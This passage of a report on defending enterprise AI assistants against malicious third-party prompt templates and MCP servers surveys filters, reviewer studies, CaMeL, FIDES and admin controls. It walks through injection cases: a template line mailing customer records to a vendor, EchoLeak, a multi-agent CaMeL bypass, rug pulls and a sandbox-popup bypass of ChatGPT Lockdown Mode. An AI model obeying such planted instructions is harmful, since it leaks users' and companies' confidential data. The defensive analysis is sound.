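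The reviewer caused many of the false alarms. Lan and colleagues set its threshold very low, at 0.053, so that it missed no attacks in the calibration data, but it also flagged 98.6% of the harmless texts there. A different reviewer could do better, and the 92% figure isn't a reliable forecast for ordinary traffic, because 88% of the test texts were attacks and most of those came from one benchmark, BIPIA. Still, the test shows that sending uncertain cases to a reviewer does little to correct the filter's confident mistakes.

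A system's results also depend on what the reviewer does. *READY or Not* (2026) makes this point about business agents generally and argues that companies should measure human review as part of the system. In Yang's study, one auto-rater referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether those 47 were counted as caught or missed.

An experiment from August 2026 suggests that people can be poor reviewers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who did coding tasks and had to approve or refuse the agent's commands. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session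 and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would hardly have helped. The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, so the combined miss rate would have been 10.4% instead of 11.0%. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. In normal use, people reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so someone who reviews a whole template once may be more careful than someone who approves its actions forty times a day.

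### What agencies and vendors claim

Microsoft (2025) distinguishes between probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. A filter is probabilistic, so it can reduce risk but can't make an untrusted instruction safe. After a researcher showed that an injection could leak data through the web address of an image, Microsoft blocked that route, a deterministic defence that works whether or not a classifier detects the injection.

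Microsoft writes that its approach does not depend on blocking every injection. In its standing guidance, *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, it tells companies to expect some attacks to succeed and writes that "no single solution is sufficient". For MCP, Microsoft (2025) recommends using Prompt Shields together with controls that allow only approved packages. In 2025, security researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, an attack in which a single email could get past the injection classifier in Microsoft 365 Copilot and make the assistant leak company data.

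David C, of the National Cyber Security Centre, reaches a similar view by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form becomes a command to a database. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the text to the database separately from the command so it can't run as one. He thinks language models may never have an equivalent. He tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and prefers suppliers who can explain how they reduce it.

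OpenAI is more pessimistic about filters that screen incoming text. It says they don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because detecting one becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Its example is an email about a company restructuring that lists ordinary tasks and claims the assistant is authorised to submit an employee's details to a "compliance validation system". This worked half the time in a test on ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore added a check that detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, and either blocks the transfer or asks the user. However, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company has said some of these attacks will probably persist.

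Google uses classifiers as one of several layers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they are meant to make attacks more difficult, expensive and complex, that is, to reduce risk. Gavish similarly writes that engineers don't "solve" indirect prompt injection and then move on.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists pattern filters as one of seven kinds of control for MCP. OWASP's *Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads* (2025) also recommends human approval for sensitive actions and limits on which tools an agent can call. The page, which seems unfinished and has "abc" where its references should be, advises companies to keep lists of dangerous verbs and tool names and to reject text containing them unless a person has reviewed it. David C is wary of such lists because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. His objection rules out relying on the lists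 for anything more than quick patches for known attacks, which is how Google uses them. They would also work badly on prompt templates, since "send" and "export" are ordinary words in useful templates.

None of these organisations treats a filter as sufficient protection against untrusted instructions.

### A classifier in place of the user's approval

Anthropic comes closest to relying on an imperfect filter. In August 2026, it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A classifier now approves or blocks actions that users previously had to approve, although some low-risk actions skip the check.

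Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers that use different information. The first scans tool outputs and warns the agent if it detects a likely injection. The second checks each proposed action against the user's request. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool outputs or the agent's explanations, so an instruction on a web page can't influence it directly.

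In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of the action check blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, then tested 72 hidden-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode or other added safeguards, so almost all the resistance came from the models themselves. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that later that month, another researcher published an attack that worked in most of a small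 number of runs against Opus 5 in auto mode.

Anthropic says auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Third-party templates expose a more specific weakness, because the action check treats user messages as evidence of what the user wants, and an MCP template normally arrives as a user message. The check could therefore treat the vendor's audit line as the salesperson's own request for a copy.

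Another part of auto mode might still stop the email. The classifier is designed never to approve sending confidential data outside the company, and administrators can specify which destinations count as inside. The outcome would depend on whether the company had listed the vendor's address as trusted, which it might well have done for an established supplier.

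## Which security models could make third-party prompts safe to run?

Several security models limit what a text can make an application do, so the protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack. For example, an application can refuse to mail a customer's record to a stranger without determining whether the template containing the instruction was malicious.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives the rule behind most of these models, which is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action that can harm the system or its surroundings. Designers usually apply the rule to emails, web pages and tool outputs, and they trust the user's request. The rule is harder to apply to a third-party prompt, because the prompt is untrusted text that arrives as the user's request.

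### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, divides an agent's work between two language models. Suppose the salesperson writes a request of her own, asking the assistant to summarise the latest email from a customer called Acme and send the summary to her manager, Dana, whose address she gives. A "privileged" model reads this request and the list of tools, but no outside data. It then writes a short program:

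```
email = latest_email(sender="Acme")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this email", email)
send_email(to="dana@company.example", body=summary)
```

The interpreter, an ordinary piece of software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email, stores it in a variable and passes it to a "quarantined" model, which can read and write text but can't call tools. The interpreter stores that model's summary in another variable. The privileged model never reads the email or the summary.

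If Acme's email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the quarantined model may write a strange summary, but it can't add a fourth line to the program. When a program contains a choice, such as "if the email mentions a meeting, open the calendar", untrusted data can affect which branch runs but can't create a new one.

A fixed program is not enough. If the salesperson asks for a reply to "the address given in the email", an attacker can supply that address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such agents, works through an example in which the quarantined model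 extracts a recipient's address from an email. The address keeps its "untrusted" label until it reaches the mail tool, where a policy can reject it.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, tested CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 under the paper's own defence. CaMeL had to be adapted to the paper's test setup, which may have lowered its score. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss of usefulness in earlier AgentDojo tests as comparatively modest.

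Their own results fall in between. They tested five models on 112 professional tasks in which a coordinating agent hands work to four specialised agents. Running CaMeL in every agent lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points, so better models seem to reduce the loss but not eliminate it.

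Much of the difficulty arises because CaMeL's privileged model must write the program before any data arrives. An ordinary agent can open a record and change its plan if the contents are unexpected, but the privileged model has to plan for every case in advance. It needs the format of each tool's output, which Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add to the tool descriptions. CaMeL was also much slower than lightweight filters in the tests for *ToolFence* (2026).

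Peters-Gill and colleagues measured security by dividing AgentDojo's tools among several agents and running 949 attacks on each model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded with it. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the test can't show any benefit for that model. The researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work on GPT-5.5. The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the same weakness, which a third-party template would exploit too.

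### When the request is the untrusted part

A demonstration with three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL, shows the weakness. A user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. Someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinating agent got the details from a database agent, and both agents handled the planted instruction as data, so their programs didn't change. But the coordinating agent then put the summary in its request to a notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted and added a line to its program that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

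A vendor's template doesn't need this detour, since the client inserts its text as the user's request from the start. CaMeL's threat model counts the user's prompt as trusted, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, state explicitly. Given "summarise this account" with the line about audit copies, the privileged model would probably write:

```
record = read_customer("Acme")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this account", record)
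send_email(to="audit@vendor.example", body=summary)
```

CaMeL would then prevent anything in Acme's record from altering this program, including its last line.

The labels may not help either. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL that checks a program before any tool runs, treats values written directly into the program as trusted. These would include the vendor's address, because the privileged model copied it from the template. A policy that only required a trusted recipient would allow the email. CaMeLoT can also turn the user's prompt into requirements for the program, such as an action it must include. With this template, it could require the program to send the audit copy.

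Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem between agents by giving each agent two separate inputs, `message` for instructions and `variables` for anything derived from a tool's output. The interpreter rejects a `message` that depends on such output. No attacks succeeded after this change, which lowered task completion in the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. But a company can't just move a template into `variables`, because the agent would then have no instructions. The company needs another source for the instructions, or a way to give the vendor's text less authority than the salesperson has.

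### Labels that record who influenced what

Information-flow control is the general method of tracking where data came from and where it may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a system from Microsoft that applies it to agents. A label can hold the set of people who may read a value and the set of people who may have influenced it. When an agent combines two values, *x* and *y*, the labels combine as follows:

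readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

writers(*x* and *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

For example, the whole sales team can read Acme's record, but only the salesperson and Acme can read their emails to each other. A summary based on both can go only to the salesperson, and Acme counts as one of the parties that may have influenced it.

Costa and colleagues use these labels in two kinds of policy. An integrity policy allows a consequential action only if trusted sources alone determined it. A confidentiality policy allows data to leave only if every recipient is a permitted reader of that data.

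An integrity policy applied to every message would stop most useful work, because one untrusted email in the conversation would block every later action. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data in variables, much as CaMeL does. It can also have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about that data, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer is too short to carry an instruction, so a policy can let the main model act on it.

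On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies off, and none against FIDES with them on. The unprotected agent completed 84% of ordinary tasks, averaged over the four environments. With policies on, the same agent completed 42% and FIDES completed 50%. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, that 8-point lead grew to 16 points. The security result is partly due to how the team labeled its data, because it marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used that field. A company would have to label its data without such a list, and any field it wrongly trusted would leave a gap in its defenses.

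FIDES labels user messages as trusted by default but allows other labels, so a company could mark the vendor's template as untrusted. FIDES would then treat the whole run as influenced by the vendor, and its integrity policy would block every consequential action in it. A template that sends a follow-up email or updates the record would not work, but "Summarise this account" still could if the company doesn't class reading a record or showing an answer on the salesperson's screen as consequential.

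The confidentiality policy doesn't depend on who wrote the request. If the vendor isn't a permitted reader of Acme's record, the audit mail fails even when the company has mistakenly trusted the template. Some designs skip this policy for trusted requests, on the assumption that a user who sends confidential data somewhere means to. That's reasonable for a request the salesperson typed, but she never read the vendor's text, so third-party prompts shouldn't get the same exception.

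FIDES controls the data that an agent sends, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. Suppose the template tells the assistant to open the vendor's help page only for customers with large contracts. The page request would contain nothing from the customer's record, but the vendor could infer from the visit alone that the customer has a large contract. Costa and colleagues consider a ban on all such signals too restrictive to be practical.

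### Permissions attached to the template

Marking a template as untrusted leaves it with almost no authority, while treating it as the salesperson's request gives it all of hers. A permission list, or manifest, lets the company choose something in between. The assistant may then do only what appears in all three of these sets:

allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ template's permissions ∩ company policy

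The list for the "summarise this account" template could allow one tool, which reads the record of the customer the salesperson entered, and one output destination, her screen. Another template might be allowed to save a draft in her mailbox but not to send it. This avoids the confused deputy problem because each template has its own limits.

Software can enforce such a list without interpreting the template's wording. It may not even have to wait for a forbidden call. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the agent's program into a diagram of every path it could take, and a standard tool called a model checker tests the diagram against rules written in temporal logic. A rule against sending mail would be:

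**AG** ¬call_send_email

Here **AG** means "at every step on every path" and ¬ means "not". The program with the audit line breaks this rule, so the checker would reject it before the assistant had opened Acme's record. The checker also returns the path that breaks the rule, which the privileged model can use to repair the program. Because the method simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe program.

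The company has to approve each template's permission list itself, because a vendor that wants audit copies will ask for permission to send mail. Reviewing the list is much easier than reviewing the template's wording, since a manager who knows nothing about prompt injection can still ask why a summary template needs to send mail. But somebody has to maintain a list for each template, and if the lists are so narrow that templates keep failing, staff will press for broader ones. MCP's entry for a prompt has no field for permissions, so the company would need to store them separately.

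The application should also keep the salesperson's goal separate from the vendor's wording. When she picks the command and enters "Acme", she wants a summary of the Acme account. The company could write its own sentence stating that goal and give it to the privileged model instead of the template. The vendor's text, including the audit line, would go with the record to the quarantined model. That text could still shape the summary, but the quarantined model cannot call any tools, so the audit line could not cause it to send mail.

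This arrangement follows from CaMeL's design, but the CaMeL and FIDES experiments described here put their attacks in data, so they did not test it. The vendor could also no longer decide which records the assistant opens or in what order, and that procedure may be much of what the company is paying for. To keep the procedure, the company would have to let the privileged model read the template, and the permission list would become the main protection.

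### The audit line under a rule about recipients

Suppose the company's single rule is that the assistant may send mail only to addresses on the company's list. The salesperson runs the template, and the privileged model writes the program with the audit line. The interpreter reads the record and gets the summary. At the last line, it doesn't find the vendor's address on the list, so it refuses the call. The salesperson can still have her summary, and the log shows that the template tried to mail an unlisted address. If the contract provides for audit copies, an administrator can add the vendor's address to the list.

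A list of addresses is a crude control, though. The vendor's support desk may already be on it because staff send fault reports there, so the template could name that address instead. It could also direct Acme's summary to another customer on the list. To prevent this, the rule must depend on what the mail contains, as a confidentiality policy does, so that the support desk can receive fault reports but not customer records.

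The rule about mail also doesn't cover other ways of sending data out. A template could include an instruction to put the summary in a calendar invitation, a shared file or a URL. But a confidentiality label on the record would apply to every tool that checks it.

With MCP, the vendor's server fills in the template's blanks, so the client has to send it the customer's name before the assistant does anything. The vendor therefore learns which accounts the sales team is looking up. Limits on the assistant's tools don't prevent this leak. To prevent it, the company would have to obtain the unfilled template and fill it in on its own machines.

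### Agents that can do less

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models. They recommend building narrower agents and describe six patterns for doing so. The patterns mainly protect against untrusted data, and most don't stop an injection in the user's prompt. The last column of the table applies each pattern to a vendor's template.

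| Pattern | How it works | What a malicious template could still do |
|---|---|---|
| **Action selector** | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and doesn't receive their results | Pick the wrong action from the menu |
| **Plan, then execute** | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Add its own calls to the plan |
| **Map-reduce** | Separate models each read one document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the question or what happens to the answers |
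| **Dual LLM** | A model with tools makes the plan, and a model without tools reads outside data | Control the plan, if the model with tools reads the template |
| **Code, then execute** | The plan is a program, as in CaMeL | Add its own lines to the program |
| **Context minimisation** | The application deletes the prompt once the model has turned it into a query or tool call | Choose the query, but not the wording of the answer |

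The action selector suits third-party prompts best, because its limit on actions applies no matter where an instruction came from. A sales assistant with a menu of "show the record", "show open orders" and "draft a note" can't mail anything to the vendor. It also can't handle a request that nobody foresaw when writing the menu.

Context minimisation would go further and remove the vendor's influence over the final text. This would remove most of the value of a template meant to produce a good summary.

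### What signing and pinning guarantee

A permission list is useful only if the text that runs is the text the company reviewed. The vendor could publish the unfilled template and its permission list as one file. The company could then pin that file by its hash, which guarantees that every user runs the reviewed version.

To add a digital signature to a prompt template, the vendor computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows only that someone holding the private key approved exactly this file, and that person could be a vendor who wants customer data or a thief who stole the key. Signatures are still useful when an update arrives, because the company can discard files from impostors who lack the key before reviewing them.

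Pinning prevents an honest vendor's server from adapting its prompts to each user's situation. It also delays corrections, because a company with a faulty version keeps running it until somebody approves the new one. Pinning also doesn't cover any web page that the assistant reads on the template's instructions.

### What companies can use in late 2026

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT is much simpler than CaMeL or FIDES, but customers can already turn it on. The company announced it in February 2026 and extended it to more accounts in June. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes it as an optional setting for higher-risk users. It limits ChatGPT's outgoing connections rather than trying to recognise injections, so a successful injection has fewer ways to send data to the attacker.

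According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting turns off agent mode and deep research, restricts browsing to stored copies of web pages, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files. These are large losses for anyone who wants an agent. Willison (2026) infers from the feature's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect a user's data from a determined attacker.

For third-party prompts, Lockdown Mode's treatment of connected services matters most. On personal accounts, it blocks live access to outside services when that access conflicts with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable every app or MCP connection, and administrators decide which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them to enable only apps they trust, and to avoid even a trusted app's write actions unless they can confirm that an attacker couldn't observe the effect.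 The sales assistant's protection would therefore again depend on somebody's opinion of the vendor. Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Check Point, a security company, found a way around the limits, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). ChatGPT can show a preview of a web page inside a conversation. The preview runs in a sandbox, a closed area that keeps the page away from the user's data and requires the user's consent before the page makes outside connections. ChatGPT intercepted direct attempts to open a new window, but a page could create a second frame inside the preview and open a popup from there. The sandbox's restrictions didn't apply to the popup, so it could send the user's chats to an attacker. In the desktop application, this could happen without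 a click.

A malicious GPT could deliver the attack. GPTs are customised versions of ChatGPT that other people can write and share, so their instructions are third-party prompts. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that the company made the fix on its own servers.

The bypass came from a fault in one feature of the application, which OpenAI could find and close, whereas nobody can find and block every possible wording of an injection. The bypass is therefore not evidence against limiting connections as a method, but it does show that such a limit covers only the routes its designers thought of, and only if they implemented it correctly. A mistake in CaMeL's interpreter or FIDES's policies could open a similar gap.

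The more ambitious designs are less mature. CaMeL's code is public, and Microsoft has published a FIDES tutorial, but the evidence for both comes from benchmarks. Researchers were still finding basic weaknesses in October 2026, such as CaMeL's failure to protect requests between agents. Products have adopted parts of these designs, including Claude's restrictions on outgoing traffic and Microsoft's block on leaks through image addresses. A company that wanted separate permissions for each vendor template would probably have to build much of the system itself.

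### Harm that stays within the permissions

Suppose the company does all this, so the template can read one record and write on the salesperson's screen but can't send anything anywhere. The vendor can still slant what she reads, for example by playing down complaints about its own product, using only tool calls that the company has approved.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in FIDES, where an instruction in an email can make the quarantined model write an empty summary. They suggest a stricter policy that rejects any action whose content depends on untrusted text. That policy would reject every summary produced with a vendor's template, because the vendor's wording influences all of them. OpenAI also warns that an injected instruction can still cause a wrong answer in Lockdown Mode.

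The harm can then spread through the salesperson. If the summary persuades her to offer Acme an unnecessary discount, she will send the offer with her own permissions to an address on the list.

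## Should companies restrict third-party prompts until such models exist?

The argument for restricting third-party prompts has five premises:

1. Someone outside the company writes the prompt and can usually change it later.
2. The assistant follows the prompt with the permissions of the employee who runs it.
3. Filters can't reliably tell a malicious instruction from a legitimate one.
4. Companies can't yet buy a security model that would contain the damage when a filter fails.
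5. Writing the same prompts in-house costs little.

If all five are true, a company that refuses outside prompts loses little and avoids a risk it cannot otherwise control. The first three describe most current agents well. The fourth and fifth are only partly true, which weakens the case for a complete ban but leaves a good case for narrower restrictions.

### Testing the premises

The first premise holds for MCP prompts unless the company gets the unfilled template and runs its own copy. In that case, the vendor is still the author but can no longer change the text.

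Who wrote a prompt matters even when the vendor already stores the company's customer records. The vendor would learn little from a copy of a summary of those records, but the assistant can often read much more. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and the customer support system. A hostile instruction from any one of these could direct the agent to collect data from the other four.

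The supplier may also not be the company the customer thinks it is. When Errico and colleagues wrote their paper, Slack had no official MCP server, but the main public library of Python software offered two unofficial ones, `slack-mcp-server` and `slack-mcp-server-v2`. An employee who trusted Slack might have installed either without realizing that someone else had made it. A contract with a genuine vendor gives the company someone to sue, which probably deters deliberate misuse by the vendor, but it doesn't deter a thief who has taken over the vendor's account.

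The second premise is true by default, but it's the one a company can do the most about. An assistant with no way to send data out can't deliver an audit copy, whoever wrote the prompt.

The third premise has the most evidence. Filters often fail against attackers who adapt, and no filter can reliably classify the audit line without information about what the contract allows.

The fourth argument holds for designs such as CaMeL and for separate permissions for each template, because a company would largely have to build these itself. But some commercial products already include cruder limits. In ChatGPT, for example, administrators can let some connected services read data but not change or send anything.

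What a company loses by replacing third-party prompts with its own depends on what those prompts contain. Somebody in the sales team could write a prompt to summarise an account in an afternoon. But if the vendor's version saves a minute per summary, a company that produces two hundred summaries a day would lose more than three hours of staff time daily by switching. Other prompts contain knowledge the customer doesn't have, such as how to query the vendor's database efficiently.

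GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, recommends in *MCP server usage in your company* that companies leave MCP on and, "if necessary", limit staff to an approved list of servers, because the servers give developers valuable tools. Errico and colleagues want tighter controls, but they repeat another source's claim that organisations save 50% to 70% of the time spent on routine tasks after adopting MCP. That figure covers MCP as a whole, so it can't show what a company would lose by keeping the tools and writing its own prompts.

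### Four things to restrict

Companies can restrict third-party prompts by controlling where they come from, whether they run automatically, whether their text can change, or what the assistant may do while following them. Each restriction stops a different kind of attack.

Restricting prompt sources, as LangSmith's SDK does by default, blocks prompts from unknown publishers. It does not protect against an approved vendor that turns hostile or loses control of its account.

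A ban on automatic execution would stop an agent from loading a skill nobody asked for. It would not affect the audit line, because the salesperson picks the template from the menu herself.

Limiting changes to templates prevents rug pulls, in which someone adds a harmful line after the company has approved the template. If the line was there from the start, the company depends on its reviewer to notice it.

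Companies should limit permissions first, because that works whichever of these things goes wrong, and control changes second. Limits on sources are the easiest to enforce, and most of the settings in current products restrict sources.

### Do registries and users notice malicious servers?

Approval policies assume somebody can tell a bad server or prompt from a good one. *Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on public registries and users.

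For the first test, they wrote an MCP server that offered weather forecasts. Its code contained two functions whose names differed by one letter, with the supposedly malicious one hidden below many blank lines. They stated in the project's documentation that the server simulated an attack. They submitted it to Smithery, MCP.so and Glama, three sites that together listed about 25,000 servers by June 2025. All three accepted it without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use".

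This result is weaker than it sounds because the hidden function did nothing harmful, so a code scan had no real attack to find. But it does show that a server could get a safety label even though its own documentation described it as malicious. The sites also link to the code on GitHub instead of storing it, so an author can change a server after it is listed. MCP's official registry offers even less assurance. According to Errico and colleagues, it requires publishers to prove they control a GitHub repository or a web domain, but it doesn't require a code review or malware scan.

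For the second test, Song and colleagues built an imitation registry with 13 servers, four of them malicious. They asked 20 people to choose servers for an agent that plans trips and didn't mention any danger. The participants chose about three servers each, and 15 of the 20 picked at least one malicious server. Someone who chose three at random would do so with a probability of

1 − (9/13 × 8/12 × 7/11) ≈ 0.71

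The participants, at 75%, did no better than chance. That is understandable, since nobody had warned them and most judged the servers by their functions.

The researchers then told the participants that four of the servers were malicious and asked which ones. One person found all four, and eight found none. Training seems to have helped. The six participants who worked in security found 2.2 on average, compared with 0.7 for the other fourteen, although one of the six found none. Rug pulls were especially hard to recognise. Even after the researchers identified the malicious servers, only one participant could explain how that attack worked.

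Nine participants also admitted that, after using MCP for a while, they had stopped reading permission requests closely. One of them, the person who had found all four malicious servers, now tended to "just approve everything by default". Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests the same problem on a larger scale.

The study recruited twenty people through universities and then through each other, which is too few to estimate rates precisely, and they had nothing of their own at risk on the imitation site. It is still good evidence against leaving the decision to each user. It is less informative about how a trained reviewer would do when reading a one-page template with the contract at hand, which is what a careful company would arrange.

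### Four policies, from strictest to loosest

Under the strictest policy, the company runs no third-party prompts. A colleague writes "summarise this account" themselves, so the vendor has no template to put the audit line in. A stranger could still put a similar line in an email, so the company needs its other defences as much as before.

This policy can be far more disruptive than spending an afternoon writing prompts, because the settings in current products mostly apply to whole servers. A company that blocks the vendor's server to keep out its prompts also loses the tools that read the customer records.

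The ban is likely to fail when staff go around it. A salesperson who wants the old template back can paste one from a website into the assistant, or use a personal account that the company doesn't manage. This is a serious objection if the company offers no replacements, but it has less force if the company supplies good templates of its own and answers requests for others quickly.

In-house prompts can be unsafe too. Someone with a stolen login could rewrite a template that the whole sales team trusts, so the company should require a second person to approve every change. The company can apply that safeguard more easily to its own templates than to a vendor's.

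The second policy is an allow-list of prompts, each fixed at the version that passed review. A reviewer reads the unfilled template from the vendor, and the company stores the approved copy. When the vendor adds the audit line, the new version doesn't run. The reviewer sees one new sentence containing an address and can ask the vendor why it is there.

A company only has to review the prompts it uses, not those of all 25,000 servers, so review scales better than critics usually claim. If the sales team has a dozen templates, each changes once a month, and a review takes half an hour, the reviews take six hours a month. A company with thousands of skills couldn't review them all this way, but it could reserve human review for those that run with sensitive permissions and block the rest from using such permissions.

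The policy also has the usual drawbacks of pinning, and it requires a vendor willing to share the unfilled template. It is most likely to fail because a reviewer accepts a plausible explanation, such as "for audit", or approves changes without reading them when the queue is too long.

Under the third policy, staff can run any prompt, but the assistant first shows them the whole text and then works without its sensitive tools. For the sales assistant, these would be the tools that send anything outside the company or change a record. The salesperson might notice the audit line the first time, but by her fifth summary of the day she probably wouldn't be reading the text. She would still be protected because the assistant wouldn't have its mail tool.

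This policy needs no reviewers and suits templates that only summarise or draft. It rules out templates meant to send a follow-up or update a record. It can fail if the company overlooks a way for data to leave, such as a link in the assistant's reply with customer data in its address. It also can't prevent a slanted summary.

The loosest policy is to allow any third-party prompt that passes a filter. This takes little work to set up and keeps the full benefit of an open ecosystem. But the filter would probably miss the audit line, the copy would go to the vendor, and the only sign of the failure might be a normal email in the logs.

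Companies can still reasonably allow unrestricted use of third-party prompts with some agents. Errico and colleagues cite the "lethal trifecta", Simon Willison's name for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Someone who manipulates an agent with all three can make it leak data. A third-party prompt always brings in untrusted content, so a company that allows these prompts freely should remove one of the other two. For example, a writing assistant that can't open company files has little to leak.

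The sales assistant has private data and a mail tool, so it needs more than a filter. The second policy suits it best, along with a rule from the third that customer records can't leave the company while a vendor's template is running. A hospital whose assistant reads patient files might prefer the first policy, at least for prompts that staff could easily write themselves.

### What administrators can enforce in late 2026

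Products start from very different defaults. Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* lists eight levels of control for Claude Code, from no MCP servers at all to no restrictions, and the last of these is the default. In Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic, owners decide on requests to connect outside services. The other entries in the table come from OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) and xAI's *Grok Business / Enterprise*. ("Connectors" and "apps" are these companies' names for connections to outside services.)

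| Product | Default | What an administrator can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code** | Anyone can connect any MCP server | A fixed set of servers, an approved list, or no servers |
| **Claude Team and Enterprise** | Members can request connectors on Team; requests are off on Enterprise | Approval or blocking of each connector, and limits on its actions |
| **ChatGPT Business** | Apps are on | Which apps the whole workspace can use |
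| **ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu** | New workspaces start with a selected set of apps; later plugins and apps are generally off | Access by role and, for many apps, individual actions |
| **GitHub Copilot** | No approved list until an administrator writes one | Approved and blocked servers in the Copilot app, its command-line tool and VS Code |
| **Grok Business** | Only people with team management permissions can add connectors | Which connectors the team can use |

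Anthropic checks connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but it doesn't audit the security of any MCP server. OpenAI likewise tells customers they are responsible for vetting the outside apps they add. Yet 80% of the participants in the study by Song and colleagues thought the platform should be the gatekeeper. Employees may therefore assume that somebody has checked a server when nobody has.

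GitHub's approved list identifies a remote server by its web address and a local one by the exact command that starts it. It can also match servers by name, but GitHub warns that this is not a security control, because users can rename servers. If the settings file contains an error, Copilot blocks servers.

Approving an address restricts where a prompt comes from but not what it contains, so the vendor in the example could add the audit line and still be on the approved list. Approving a command gives more control because the command can include a version number. An administrator who had approved only a command for version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would have blocked version 1.0.16, which added the hidden copy. Without a version number, some common commands fetch the newest release every time the server starts, which Song and colleagues identify as an easy way to carry out a rug pull.

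ChatGPT comes closer to the second policy. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT takes a "frozen" snapshot of a server's tools and their inputs when an administrator first approves the server for a workspace. Later changes take effect only after an administrator has reviewed and published them. New actions are off by default, and the administrator can see what has changed in the old ones. The main inconvenience is that ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators of changes, so they may first hear of one from a colleague whose task has failed. OpenAI doesn't mention prompt templates when describing this protection.

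According to OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT*, a scan of every uploaded skill can block it or mark it for review, but OpenAI warns that the scan "should not replace your own review". Enterprise administrators can decide separately who may upload skills, share them, publish them to everyone or install them for colleagues. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* describes a VS Code policy that blocks skills, instructions and MCP servers that users have added themselves, and another that limits plugins to approved marketplaces.

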